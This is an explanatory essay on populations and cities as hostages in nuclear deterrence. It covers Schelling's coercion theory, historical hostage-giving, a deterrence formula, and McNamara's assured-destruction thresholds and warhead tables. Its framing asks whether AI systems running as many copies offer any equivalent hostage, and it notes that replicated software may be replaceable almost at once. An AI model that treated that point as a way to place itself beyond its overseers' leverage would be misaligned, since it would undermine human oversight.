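# Populations and Territory as Hostages in Nuclear Deterrence, and Whether Stateless Groups or AI Systems Have an Equivalent

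## Deterrence by threatening what an enemy values

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from doing something by convincing them that it would turn out badly for them. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union practised it with nuclear weapons. Neither could count on stopping the other's bombers and missiles, so each threatened to respond to an attack by destroying the attacker's cities, industry and leadership. Strategists called the things under threat "hostages", meaning anything an actor values that an opponent can destroy and will spare if the actor complies. Most of the Cold War's hostages were people living at home in cities.

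Strategists developed this form of deterrence for two governments that each ruled a large territory and population. It is far less clear what could be threatened in the same way to deter an armed group without a state, or an artificial intelligence (AI) system running as many copies on many servers. Whether such actors lack something that governments have depends on how the original threat worked.

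### Force, threats and targets

The American economist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, distinguished brute force from coercion. A strong enough army can use brute force to take or keep what its government wants. It can also use coercion, hurting people or threatening to hurt them until they hand it over. A tank can push through a crossroads whatever the other drivers want. The driver of an ordinary car has to threaten a collision, usually one that would damage both cars, and hope that the other driver has seen him and values his own safety. Schelling remarked that this threat does not work against an unmanned vehicle.

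Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt succeeds best when it is held in reserve, because victims have a reason to comply only if they can avoid pain still to come. Even when two countries' military strengths cancel out, each may still be able to ruin the other. The same killing can be either brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. In Schelling's example, hunting down Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make the survivors behave as the authorities wished was coercion. Coercion depends on the survivors having a choice, so a coercive threat always needs at least an implied promise to spare those who comply.

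Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial makes an act unlikely to succeed, as when a jeweller installs a steel vault. Deterrence by punishment threatens to destroy something the actor values if they go ahead, as when a court jails burglars. Schelling pointed out that the fewer people the court has to jail, the better the threat has worked.

Strategists also sort nuclear targets into two groups. Countervalue targeting is aimed at what an enemy values, such as the factories and apartment blocks of Leningrad. Counterforce targeting is aimed at weapons and military forces, such as a bomber base. The hostage idea depends on countervalue targeting, though governments have not always liked to say so. Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, describes current US strategy as targeting opponents' nuclear forces, and he thinks this adds to the danger of escalation. The Department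 of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) disclaims any reliance on "a counter-value or minimum-deterrence approach", in a passage quoted in Schneider's *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance* (2025). Yet the same passage puts first the need to threaten "what adversaries value most", which still amounts to holding something hostage, though not necessarily a city.

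### Hurting an enemy without defeating him first

Governments have always been able to threaten populations, but when opponents were roughly equal in strength, they usually had to defeat the other side's army first. Schelling took one of his examples from the Greek soldier and writer Xenophon, who fought in Asia Minor under a Persian commander. The Persians first had to scatter the enemy's soldiers and occupy the land. Then the commander burned the villages and sent prisoners into the hills to warn the remaining inhabitants that their villages would be next. Schelling called victory in battle "the price of admission", since the benefit came from the threat that followed.

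Weak opponents were an exception, because colonial powers could go straight to burning villages when nobody could stop them. When Julius Caesar governed Gaul, he kept several hundred hostages from tribes he distrusted so that he could threaten those tribes without mounting an expedition.

The two world wars mostly fit the older pattern. In the First, neither German nor Allied troops could reach most of the enemy's civilians until they broke through the enemy's lines. In the Second, aircraft could fly over the armies, and both sides bombed cities partly in the hope of frightening the enemy into giving up. In Europe the bombing did not work quickly enough. Germany's V-2 rocket was almost purely a weapon of intimidation, but it carried only conventional explosive. Schelling saw the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan as the great exception, and read them as a threat to the whole country, meant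 to influence the survivors in Tokyo. But American forces had already done much of the fighting the older pattern required, because they first had to get close enough for their aircraft to reach Japan.

Schelling argued that nuclear weapons did not create the ability to kill a nation. Against defenceless people, he wrote, they can do little that "cannot be done with an ice pick". By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could probably have exterminated its people by bombing, blockade and disease, given enough time and a persistence in killing that he thought unimaginable.

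Nuclear weapons did change the speed of war. A war that once took years might now take a day, leaving little time to reconsider or negotiate. They also changed the order of events. Armies shield the country behind them, so a government used to have to win before it could do the most harm to the enemy's people, and the loser could not do the same in return. A government with nuclear weapons can devastate an enemy's society while the enemy's army is still intact. Even the losing side can do this, so winning no longer protects the winner's people.

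He qualified this by saying that nuclear weapons *may* make that difference. If a surprise attack can destroy them on the ground, their owner cannot credibly threaten revenge.

### The exchange of hostages

An argument Schelling had published six years earlier depends mainly on that qualification. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) described the nuclear "balance of terror", if stable, as a massive modern version of an ancient institution, the exchange of hostages.

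People once handed over hostages to guarantee their promises. Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, stresses that medieval hostages were "given, not taken", and that they secured agreements ranging from treaties to financial deals. The party holding a hostage could in principle kill them if the promise was broken, but rarely did so even though agreements were often broken, which suggests that the threat was much weaker than it sounds.

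A late and well-documented case of hostage-giving dates from 1748, when the powers ending the War of the Austrian Succession agreed to return their conquests. France could leave the Low Countries within six weeks, but Britain needed much longer to return Cape Breton, off the Atlantic coast of Canada, because of the distance. France would have to go first and trust Britain to follow. Article IX of the *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle* (1748) therefore required Britain to send "two persons of rank and consideration" to remain in France until reliable word came that Britain had restored the island.

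Eagles (2018), in *'Persons of Rank and Distinction'*, follows the two hostages, Lord Cathcart and the earl of Sussex. They enjoyed their stay, dining with Louis XV and worrying about getting extra supplies from London for their entertaining. The French declared themselves satisfied in August 1749, but the two men stayed until October. The arrangement caused outrage in Britain, not least because France sent no hostages in return. Britain did give up Cape Breton, but the outcome alone cannot show whether the hostages had much influence on that decision.

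Applying the idea to nuclear weapons, Schelling asked why it should matter who shoots first if either superpower can obliterate the other. He answered that a threat of revenge deters only if the means of revenge survive the attack. He compared superpowers without such protection to two gunfighters in a Western. Each can kill the other, but the faster one lives, so each has reason to draw early and knows that the other does too. One may shoot in self-defence only because he expects the other to do the same. If both were sure of living long enough to fire back with a steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early. Schelling defined the balance as stable when a first strike by either side could not destroy the other's ability to strike back.

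Strategists call this retaliation by surviving forces a second strike, and it was harder to guarantee than many people assumed. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) examined a journalist's claim that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it, even if the ten stood at separate bases in extremely strong shelters. Survival was one of six requirements. A retaliatory force also had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and after an attack someone had to be left to make the decision and pass on the order. The bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, get past its defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. President John F. Kennedy's 1961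 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted as an authoritative statement of US policy, similarly required that enough forces survive a first strike and get through to inflict "unacceptable losses".

Schelling counted weapons by how many would survive an attack. By that measure, 200 bombers that are safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must halve the force, which takes one shot per target, or about 200 missiles. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs two shots per target, or 800 missiles, and if it starts with 800, three shots per target, or 2,400. In general, cutting a force of N missiles down to 100 takes about N × log₂(N/100) attacking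 missiles, assuming that the attacker fires them all at once and cannot see which targets are already destroyed. A balance between two large arsenals can therefore be steadier than one between two small ones, so reducing the number of weapons does not necessarily reduce the danger. Schelling warned, however, that the model was too simple to make a strong case for an arms race.

The type of weapon also affects the incentive to strike first. A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles is most useful before they launch, so it gives its owner a reason to fire first and the other side a reason to fire even sooner. A weapon that can kill only city-dwellers creates no such incentive, because using it first would leave the enemy's retaliatory force intact and provoke the response its owner fears. Schelling therefore called a weapon that can hurt only people "profoundly defensive".

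Schelling found submarines carrying missiles for use against populations reassuring if they were hard to find. He thought Americans should want the Soviet Union to have them too, since a government that feels safe from a first strike has less reason to launch one. He wrote that the US Navy had to keep looking for ways to detect submarines, while perhaps hoping that it would never succeed. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 1960), an essay from the same year, says that "inhumane" weapons "acquire virtue" on these grounds. "Defensive" here describes the incentives such weapons create, and they would still kill civilians if used. Few weapons are purely defensive even in this sense. By Schelling's own account, most can survive an attack and strike back but are also of some use in a first strike.

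Long-range missiles made it possible to hold whole populations hostage without capturing them. A hostage gives leverage because someone else can kill him, and custody used to be the only dependable way to gain that power. Schelling's 1966 chapter retells Herodotus's story of Hippias, the tyrant of Athens, who was besieged on the Acropolis with plenty of food and drink. The besiegers would probably have given up and gone home, but they caught the children of the besieged being smuggled out of the country, and Hippias's side agreed to leave Attica within five days. Schelling observed that if a weapon can kill children at long distance, nobody needs to catch them first. Missiles gave each superpower this hold over the other's families from thousands of miles away.

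In Schelling's bargain, each government tacitly undertakes not to launch a major surprise attack and leaves its whole population exposed as security. No court could award damages for a breach, so hostages might be the only way for two such distrustful parties to strike a bargain. In 1748 only Britain gave hostages, and Cathcart and Sussex could go home once Britain had left Cape Breton. Here both sides give hostages, who stay exposed for as long as the bargain lasts because a promise not to attack is never finished. Schelling conceded that a country might not want to pledge so many people for this one understanding, and he limited the argument to major surprise attack, leaving aside smaller wars and trouble started by third parties.

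US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara applied the same logic to war itself. In a June 1962 speech he proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should aim mainly at the enemy's military forces and spare its cities, to give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. He said this was close to how governments had always thought about conventional war. Schelling thought the proposal was sensible but the comparison was wrong. Earlier armies had fought each other first because they could not reach the people behind the lines. Under McNamara's plan, the United States would be able to attack cities on the first day but would choose to wait, because it could use a city as a threat only while the city was still standing.

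## What makes something usable as a hostage

A city that is still standing can serve as a hostage, but a threat to hurt works only on someone who can feel pain or has something to lose. Schelling's remark about the unmanned vehicle in *The Diplomacy of Violence* points to this condition. An empty car rolling downhill has nobody inside to fear a collision or steer away from it. If someone elsewhere can steer the car or call it back, the threat has to reach that person and concern something they would mind losing, which may or may not be the car.

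### The calculation behind a threat

Even someone with plenty to lose will ignore a threat if he expects the same damage whether or not he complies. Deterrence depends on how much worse off the forbidden act would make him. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models cyberattacks in which the victim cannot be sure who attacked, or whether anyone did. In the model, a potential attacker strikes only if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation.

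Let B be the gain from the act and L the loss if the threatener carries out the punishment. Let q1 be the chance of punishment after acting and q0 the chance of punishment after complying. On average, acting is worth B − q1 × L, and complying is worth −q0 × L. The threat deters the act when complying is worth more, which rearranges to:

(q1 − q0) × L > B

Suppose that B is 10 and L is 100. If the probability of punishment is 0.8 after the act and 0.1 after compliance, acting adds 0.7 × 100 = 70 to the expected loss, which outweighs the gain of 10. Now suppose that the threatener punishes so indiscriminately that q0, the probability of punishment after compliance, rises to 0.75. The target then expects to lose 75 by complying and 80 by acting. Acting adds only 5 to the expected loss, so the gain of 10 is worth taking. This is why indiscriminate punishment fails to deter. Harsher punishment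 is a poor remedy, because at these probabilities L would have to exceed 200 for the threat to work.

For the left-hand side of the formula to be large enough, a hostage has to meet five conditions:

1. The person who decides must value it.
2. The threatener must be able to find and destroy it.
3. Its owner must be unable to hide, move or replace it in time.
4. The threatener must spare it if the owner complies.
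5. Destroying it must not cost the threatener more than the threatener will bear.

The loss, L, is high when the owner values the thing and cannot replace it. The probability of losing it after defying the threat, q1, is high when the threatener can find it, the owner cannot move it out of reach, and the threatener is willing to destroy it. The probability of losing it after complying, q0, is low when the threatener spares those who comply. Because the formula multiplies L by the difference between q1 and q0, even a very large loss gives no leverage if that difference is zero, as it is when the threatener cannot find the thing.

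### Who would feel the loss

The people who suffer from a bomb are often not the people who decide how to respond to it. During the early air raids on London in 1940, Prime Minister Winston Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. Schelling wrote that the bombs were pure violence to Londoners but a source of inefficiency to Churchill and his government, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work or afraid to go. Schelling thought fear of "a few casualties" was never going to force Churchill's decisions. The example doesn't show how Churchill would have responded to a threat to kill most of London at once, which is closer to what nuclear weapons made possible.

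What an actor has to lose also depends on the kind of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues suggest that North Korea may be more willing than the United States to launch cyberattacks because it has no vulnerable technology sector for cyber retaliation to disrupt. A government trying to deter North Korea may therefore need to threaten something else that North Korea values. In their model, a defender always benefits from gaining a retaliatory weapon more destructive than any it already has, but a less destructive one can weaken deterrence.

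### Finding the hostage and keeping it within reach

A threatener has to know whose possessions to destroy as well as where they are. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, the Department of Defense discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. American aircraft could have destroyed many targets in Iraq, but that would have given the teenagers no reason to stop.

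Mistakes like this lower q1 for the guilty party. They also make each attacker's risk depend on how often unrelated attackers strike. If North Korea attacks more often, investigators facing an ambiguous attack will suspect North Korea more and others less, so attacking becomes less risky for everyone else. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses for a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if he responded to every cyberattack by retaliating against Russia and China.

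An owner may move a hostage out of reach, even when the threatener knows who owns it and where it is. In 1868 the American general Philip Sheridan was at war with the Cheyennes, who could raid freely while their ponies had grass to eat and then hide in remote places for the winter. Sheridan decided to attack the winter camps because the Cheyennes would then be "helpless to move their stock and villages", according to a passage that Schelling quoted. A village could therefore be a better hostage in winter than in summer. Schelling described the attacks as punishment of the people, with no serious attempt to draw their fighters into a decisive battle.

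An owner who cannot move a hostage may still be able to replace it. In 1152 King Stephen of England was besieging a nobleman, John Marshal, at Newbury Castle. John handed over his young son William as a guarantee that he would surrender the castle, but then used the truce to restock it, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Sir William Marshal*. When Stephen threatened to execute the boy, John answered that he still had "the anvils and hammers to produce even finer ones". The line comes from a medieval biography quoted in *How Young William Marshal Was Saved from Being Catapulted into a Castle* (2014). Taken literally, it meant that William's death would be a small loss to John because he could have more sons. Most replacements take time, and the owner has to do without in the meantime, but software that runs as many identical copies may be replaceable almost immediately.

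The Christian Science Monitor's *'The Greatest Knight' is the true story of a medieval knight* raises the possibility that John was bluffing. He may have loved his son and judged, correctly, that King Stephen would not kill him. William grew up to become one of the most admired knights in England. A small L (the owner does not value the hostage) and a small q1 (the owner does not believe the threatener) have the same effect, so it is hard to tell from the outside which one made a threat fail.

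### What the threatener will do

Sometimes the threatener has good reasons to leave a hostage alone. Between 1648 and the Napoleonic wars, European monarchs mostly fought over pieces of territory, and their armies could often reach the people who lived there. Schelling pointed out that killing those people or destroying their property would have made the territory less valuable to both sides. The monarchs also had more in common with each other than with their own subjects, and attacking a rival's people directly might have discredited monarchy in general.

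A threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, though people often say otherwise. Slantchev (2014) shows this in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, with a simplified version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States blockades Cuba, and the Soviet Union decides whether to run the blockade. If the Soviet Union runs it and the United States fights, the United States loses 10 and the Soviet Union loses 5. If the United States gives in instead, it loses 15 and the Soviet Union gains 5. If the Soviet Union respects the blockade, it loses 2.

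In a hypothetical dispute over an American blockade, the United States would lose 10 in a war and the Soviet Union would lose 5. The Americans would still rather fight, because they would lose 15 by giving in. Soviet leaders who know this respect the blockade, since they lose only 2 by doing so. The American losses matter only because they determine whether the Americans would carry out the threat. The example works because its invented numbers make giving in worse than war. Nuclear retaliation is harder to justify this way because, as Schelling noted, the deaths of a hundred million people afterwards could not stop the attack that provoked them.

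One way round this is to automate retaliation so that leaders cannot back down after an attack. An automatic system deters only adversaries who know about it, however, and in the film *Dr. Strangelove* the Soviets build one without telling the Americans. Slantchev describes a more practical difficulty. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something innocent, such as a satellite falling into the atmosphere. Automation can therefore raise q0 along with q1.

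### Sparing those who comply

A threat to kill can be as ineffective when the killing is certain as when it will never happen. In a story Schelling retold, Genghis Khan at first believed that the vanquished could never be the victors' friends and had to die, so his enemies had nothing to gain by surrendering. Later he forced captives, including women, children, "aged fathers" and "favorite sons", to march ahead of his army, where they would be the first to die if anyone resisted. His opponents could now save people they cared about by giving in.

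The British air force used bombing to control tribes in Arabia in the 1920s and 1930s. In a lecture that Schelling quoted, Lord Portal, one of its senior commanders, also insisted that a tribe that broke the law had to have an alternative to being bombed and had to be told in the clearest terms what it was.

The target also has to believe that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, uses the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme to argue that severe and credible threats can fail because the target does not trust this promise, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to a book on the same theory, explains that whatever a threatener does to make a threat more credible and severe undermines the assurance that compliance will bring safety. For example, a government that has just shown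 that it is ready to bomb may have trouble convincing anyone that it will stop. Even an enemy can make the promise sincerely, because it only has to be, as the Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* words it, "if you comply, I will not harm you".

The need to spare the hostage also limits how much a threatener can destroy to prove that it is serious. Slantchev compares destroying all of an opponent's cities with destroying one and threatening the next. An opponent that has lost all its cities has every reason to retaliate as hard as possible, while one that has lost a single city still has others to save. McNamara's proposal to spare cities at the start of a nuclear war rests on the same reasoning, although Slantchev's version begins by destroying one.

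### Hostages in business

Hostages can also support cooperation. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the American economist Oliver Williamson distinguished threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry, from commitments that support alliances and trade. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he reworked his model of how a hostage can make such a commitment credible.

In the model, a supplier can make a product efficiently if it first buys specialised equipment that is useless for anything else. The buyer places an order but can cancel it later, leaving the supplier with the equipment. Suppose the equipment costs $10 and making the product costs another $30. By the time the buyer has to confirm, the product may be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even. The buyer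 then confirms half the time, so the supplier's $20 margin on confirmed orders averages $10 per order, which just covers the equipment. This is wasteful because the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than $50, even if it is worth more than the $30 it costs to make.

Suppose the buyer posts a hostage worth $10 to both of them, which the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The supplier then recovers its $10 whether or not the buyer cancels, and can lower the price to $40. Cancelling now costs the buyer $10, so the buyer does better to pay the $40 whenever the goods are worth more than $30 to it. Posting the hostage raises the buyer's average gain per order from $12.50 to $14.50.

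Williamson argued that when a hostage's only purpose is screening, meaning telling reliable customers from unreliable ones, the best hostage is worth a great deal to its giver and nothing to its holder. A reliable buyer can safely offer something precious, and a holder who has no use for it has no reason to invent a breach of contract in order to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who cherishes two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage should send the ugly one, because losing her would hurt him just as much and the holder would be less tempted to keep her.

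A supplier worried about cancellation needs a hostage that it values itself, because it has to recover the cost of the equipment. If the $10 hostage were worthless to the supplier, the supplier would have to charge about $45.50, and the buyer's average gain would fall to about $10.80, less than with no hostage. In the basic model, the ideal hostage is therefore worth the full cost of the equipment to both sides, so money would work. Outside the model, a supplier that values the hostage may try to keep it by provoking a cancellation, exaggerating what it spent on equipment or exploiting gaps in the contract.

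Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, calls these the binding and compensating effects of a hostage, and adds a signalling effect when giving one reveals something about the giver. In his simplest model, a hostage binds if the giver values it more than the gain from cheating. This is the deterrence formula with q1 set to 1 and q0 to 0, since Raub assumes that the giver loses the hostage if and only if he cheats. He borrows an example from Schelling in which a kidnapper wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then release him, because the threat of exposure deters him from going to the police.

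Threatening cities with nuclear weapons discourages a breach in the same way, but destroying them compensates nobody. Destroying Leningrad would not have repaid the United States for the loss of New York. Neither government could profit by inventing a breach to justify seizing the hostage, but each also had little to gain by destroying it after a real breach. An anonymous summary of Williamson's 1983 article rejects his whole argument on the similar grounds that, when the time comes, the holder will kill or return the hostages depending on which benefits the holder more. The objection has less force in the business model, where the holder profits from keeping the hostage.

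### Two roles of territory

The Scythians, nomads who lived north of the Black Sea, kept retreating when the Persian king Darius invaded their lands. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), Darius sent a horseman to tell their king, Idanthyrsus, to stand and fight or submit. Idanthyrsus replied that he was living as he did in peacetime, and that his people had no towns or cultivated land they would have to fight to protect. They did have the graves of their fathers, he said, and if Darius wanted to know whether the Scythians would fight, he should find the graves and try to destroy them.

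Territory can help a threatener in two ways. People may value the land itself or what they have built and planted on it, and land can keep what they value in a known place until the threatener arrives. For most governments both apply, because the cities they value stay in known places. Sometimes only one applies. The places where the Cheyennes camped in winter may have meant little to them, but lack of grazing kept their families and herds there long enough for Sheridan to attack. The Scythians valued their ancestors' graves and could not easily move them, but Darius did not know where they were. A threatener may also value the land. Europe's monarchs saw territory as a prize, which made them reluctant to ruin it.

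In 2010 William Lynn, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. Baliga and colleagues open their article with this remark, which is about tracing an attack to whoever launched it. A government that traced an attack would still have to find something the attacker valued. The Scythians had no towns or farmland, but that did not put them beyond every threat. Idanthyrsus admitted that his people might fight for something, and relied on Darius being unable to find it.

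## Cities and industry in the assured-destruction calculation

Unlike the Scythians, who could keep riding away from Darius, the Soviet Union could not move Moscow or Leningrad out of reach. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense, under Robert McNamara, relied on this to calculate how much of the Soviet Union it had to be able to destroy and how many weapons that would take.

*Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor* reports that in the autumn of 1961 McNamara wanted to avoid both a "minimum deterrence" force and one big enough for a full first strike. In June 1962 he proposed sparing cities at the start of a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of his statements compiled by military officers, reports no known Soviet response to the offer and describes him as having "outwardly fallen back" from it. By 1966 he was judging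 American forces first by "assured destruction", meaning the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack.

### Setting the thresholds

McNamara defined that destruction in percentages, which changed over the years. On 6 December 1963 he told President Lyndon Johnson that the United States should be able to destroy the Soviet government and its military controls, plus, for example, 30% of the population, 50% of industry and 150 cities. The passage appears in *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*, a critique by a former Pentagon official (Payne, 2023). In a memorandum of 3 December 1964, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces* (U.S. Department of Defense), McNamara put the figures at 25% of the population and more than two-thirds of industry.

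The best-known assured-destruction threshold is 20 to 25% of the population and 50% of industry. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Defense Department's Systems Analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith gave those figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book, McNamara used the same figures in his yearly statements to Congress, including the one of 22 January 1968.

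McNamara told Johnson in 1964 that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter Soviet leaders, but that it seemed "reasonable to assume" that destruction on this scale would finish the Soviet Union as a national society. He thought it would be intolerable to "any industrialized nation". He loosely equated 25% of the population with 55 million people, which was nearer 23% of the 240 million he projected for 1970.

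The United States used the percentages to judge whether it had enough weapons, and its plans for using them were separate. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, concluded from declassified records that American war plans had been essentially counterforce since the early 1950s. McNamara wrote in 1964 that if deterrence failed, firing everything at cities would be a poor way to limit damage to the United States. Soviet cities were hostages in the sense that American forces had to be able to destroy them, whether or not a president would ever have ordered it.

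### What each additional warhead would destroy

To work out how many weapons the percentages required, McNamara's staff estimated the damage from different numbers of one-megaton warheads, each roughly 80 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They counted only warheads that reached their targets, so the United States would have to own more than the table shows.

| Estimate | Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Share of population | Industry destroyed |
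|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthoven and Smith | 100 | 37 million | 15% | 59% |
| Enthoven and Smith | 200 | about 50 million | 21% | 72% |
| McNamara, 1964 | 100 | 25 million | 11% | 50% |
| McNamara, 1964 | 200 | 46 million | 19% | 65% |
| McNamara, 1964 | 400 | 68 million | 28% | 74% |
| McNamara, 1964 | 800 | 94 million | 39% | 77% |
| McNamara, 1964 | 1,200 | 109 million | 45% | 79% |
| McNamara, 1964 | 1,600 | 118 million | 49% | 80% |

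Enthoven and Smith's estimates are higher than those of 1964, but they also show sharply diminishing returns. In the 1964 figures, going from 100 warheads to 200 kills another 21 million people, while going from 800 to 1,600 kills another 24 million, or 3 million for each extra hundred warheads. Industrial damage levels off even sooner, rising only six percentage points between 400 warheads and 1,600.

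Returns diminish because an attacker trying to do the most damage would start with the biggest cities. The ten largest Soviet cities averaged about two million people and together had a quarter of the country's industry. The cities ranked 151st to 200th averaged fewer than 130,000 people and together had about 4% of industry. Beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would have been using each additional warhead on a town of fewer than 20,000 people.

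The real losses could have been much higher than estimated. *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* (Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel, 1985) examined a similar set of estimates that McNamara's staff made in 1967. The staff appeared to have left out radioactive fallout and the effects of economic collapse on survivors. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for Congress, warned that if the Soviet economy failed to recover, as many people could die from that as from the attack itself.

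Feiveson and colleagues calculated that about 50 "equivalent megatons" would destroy half of the Soviet Union's urban area by blast and fire. This unit accounts for the fact that the area a weapon destroys grows more slowly than its explosive yield. A weapon with a yield of Y megatons counts as Y^(2/3) equivalent megatons, so a 100-kiloton (0.1-megaton) warhead counts as about 0.2. Fifty equivalent megatons would take 50 one-megaton warheads or about 250 100-kiloton warheads. If this calculation is right, McNamara could have met his thresholds with a smaller force than his table implied.

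### A ceiling on the arsenal

Diminishing returns were useful to McNamara because the armed services kept asking for more weapons. His adviser William Kaufmann recalled in an interview, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, that McNamara kept asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?"

In 1964 McNamara calculated that, after a Soviet first strike, the missiles already authorised could still kill 105 million people and destroy about 78% of industry if all of them were aimed at population centres. The bombers could deliver about 600 more weapons, but would kill only another 10 to 15 million people and add a percentage point or two to the industrial damage. He concluded that assured destruction could not justify a proposed new bomber costing between $8.9 billion and $11.5 billion.

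He also calculated how many weapons the United States would need if it used only one type to attack the 150 or so largest Soviet cities. It would need 540 Minuteman missiles, which it kept in underground silos. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities against missiles and fired 300 of its own missiles at the silos, the United States would need 950.

In December 1963, Kermit Gordon, Johnson's budget director, argued that McNamara's own analysis made it questionable whether the country needed more than the 950 Minuteman missiles already approved. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* estimated that stopping at 950 would save $571 million in new spending authority in the 1965 budget.

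McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara had chosen a number Congress would find acceptably large and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. According to Bundy's account, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles. The calculation helped McNamara refuse those requests, but politics strongly influenced the choice of 1,000.

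Money for long-range offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion in the 1962 budget to $5.1 billion in the 1967 one, while the whole defence budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. The 1966 digest suggested that the Vietnam War may have been part of the reason. McNamara also allowed a large exception to the ceiling, since he accepted that extra long-range weapons might be worth buying if they would limit damage to the United States. The ceiling did not cover the thousands of short-range weapons that the United States was sending to Europe. By the mid-1960s, according to Feiveson and colleagues, the country had about 30,000 nuclear weapons of all kinds.

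### Why cities were easy to count

Cities suited assured-destruction planning because they are few and vulnerable, and their locations are fixed and known. According to the 1964 figures, just fifty Soviet cities held over half of the country's industry. Leitenberg explained that planners could treat the list of cities as more or less constant, so the result depended mainly on what their own weapons could do.

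Military targets are much harder to destroy than cities and factories. A missile of moderate accuracy may be able to destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one strengthened to withstand 2,000. Unlike a factory, which stays in place, a silo may also be empty by the time the missile arrives.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) and its attached target list show the difference. Planners considered U.S. and allied retaliation after a Soviet first strike in 1967. They expected 510 warheads assigned to 200 urban and industrial aiming points to destroy 79% of the floor space, with or without warning. With 15 minutes' warning, they expected 400 warheads assigned to 100 hardened missile sites to destroy 42% of the sites, but without warning they could assign only 350 warheads and expected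 to destroy 18%.

A list of military targets also grows as the enemy builds more forces. If the Soviet Union added a missile silo, American planners who wanted to destroy Soviet forces needed more warheads. Planners who wanted to destroy cities needed more only if the new missile could destroy American weapons before they were launched.

Soviet leaders could have upset the calculation by spreading people and factories across their country. There were many reports in the 1970s that they were dispersing industry, but *The Effects of Nuclear War* concluded that both population and industry were becoming more concentrated. In the 1964 estimates, a nationwide fallout shelter programme reduced the number of people killed by 400 warheads from 68 million to 51 million, but did not reduce the industrial damage.

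### Whether the thresholds measured Soviet fears

There is good reason to think that McNamara's percentages show where the damage curve flattens and very little about what Soviet leaders feared. The 150 largest Soviet cities held 27% of the population and 69% of industry, which is close to the threshold he set in 1964. That threshold was not specific to Soviet leaders, since he thought the same losses would be intolerable to any industrialised country.

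The number of warheads also changed less than the damage estimates meant to justify it. In 1964 McNamara wrote that returns began to diminish rapidly after about 400 warheads, which his table estimated would destroy 28% of the Soviet population and 74% of its industry. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he again used 400 but said they would destroy over a third of the population and half of the industry.

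Still, the shape of the curve alone cannot have settled the thresholds. Deaths level off only gradually, and going from 400 warheads to 800 still kills another 26 million people. Industrial damage does not level off at 50% either, because the first hundred warheads already destroy that much. McNamara had to use his judgment in setting the thresholds, although the curve showed that some would require far fewer warheads than others.

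It may not have mattered much if he judged the population figure badly. Bundy thought that real political leaders would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophic blunder, and ten bombs on ten cities as "a disaster beyond history". The ten largest Soviet cities held only about 8% of the population, so if Bundy was right, the thresholds were far higher than they needed to be. If Soviet leaders were instead willing to accept the loss of a quarter of their people, the missiles authorised by 1964 could still have killed 105 million, or about 44%.

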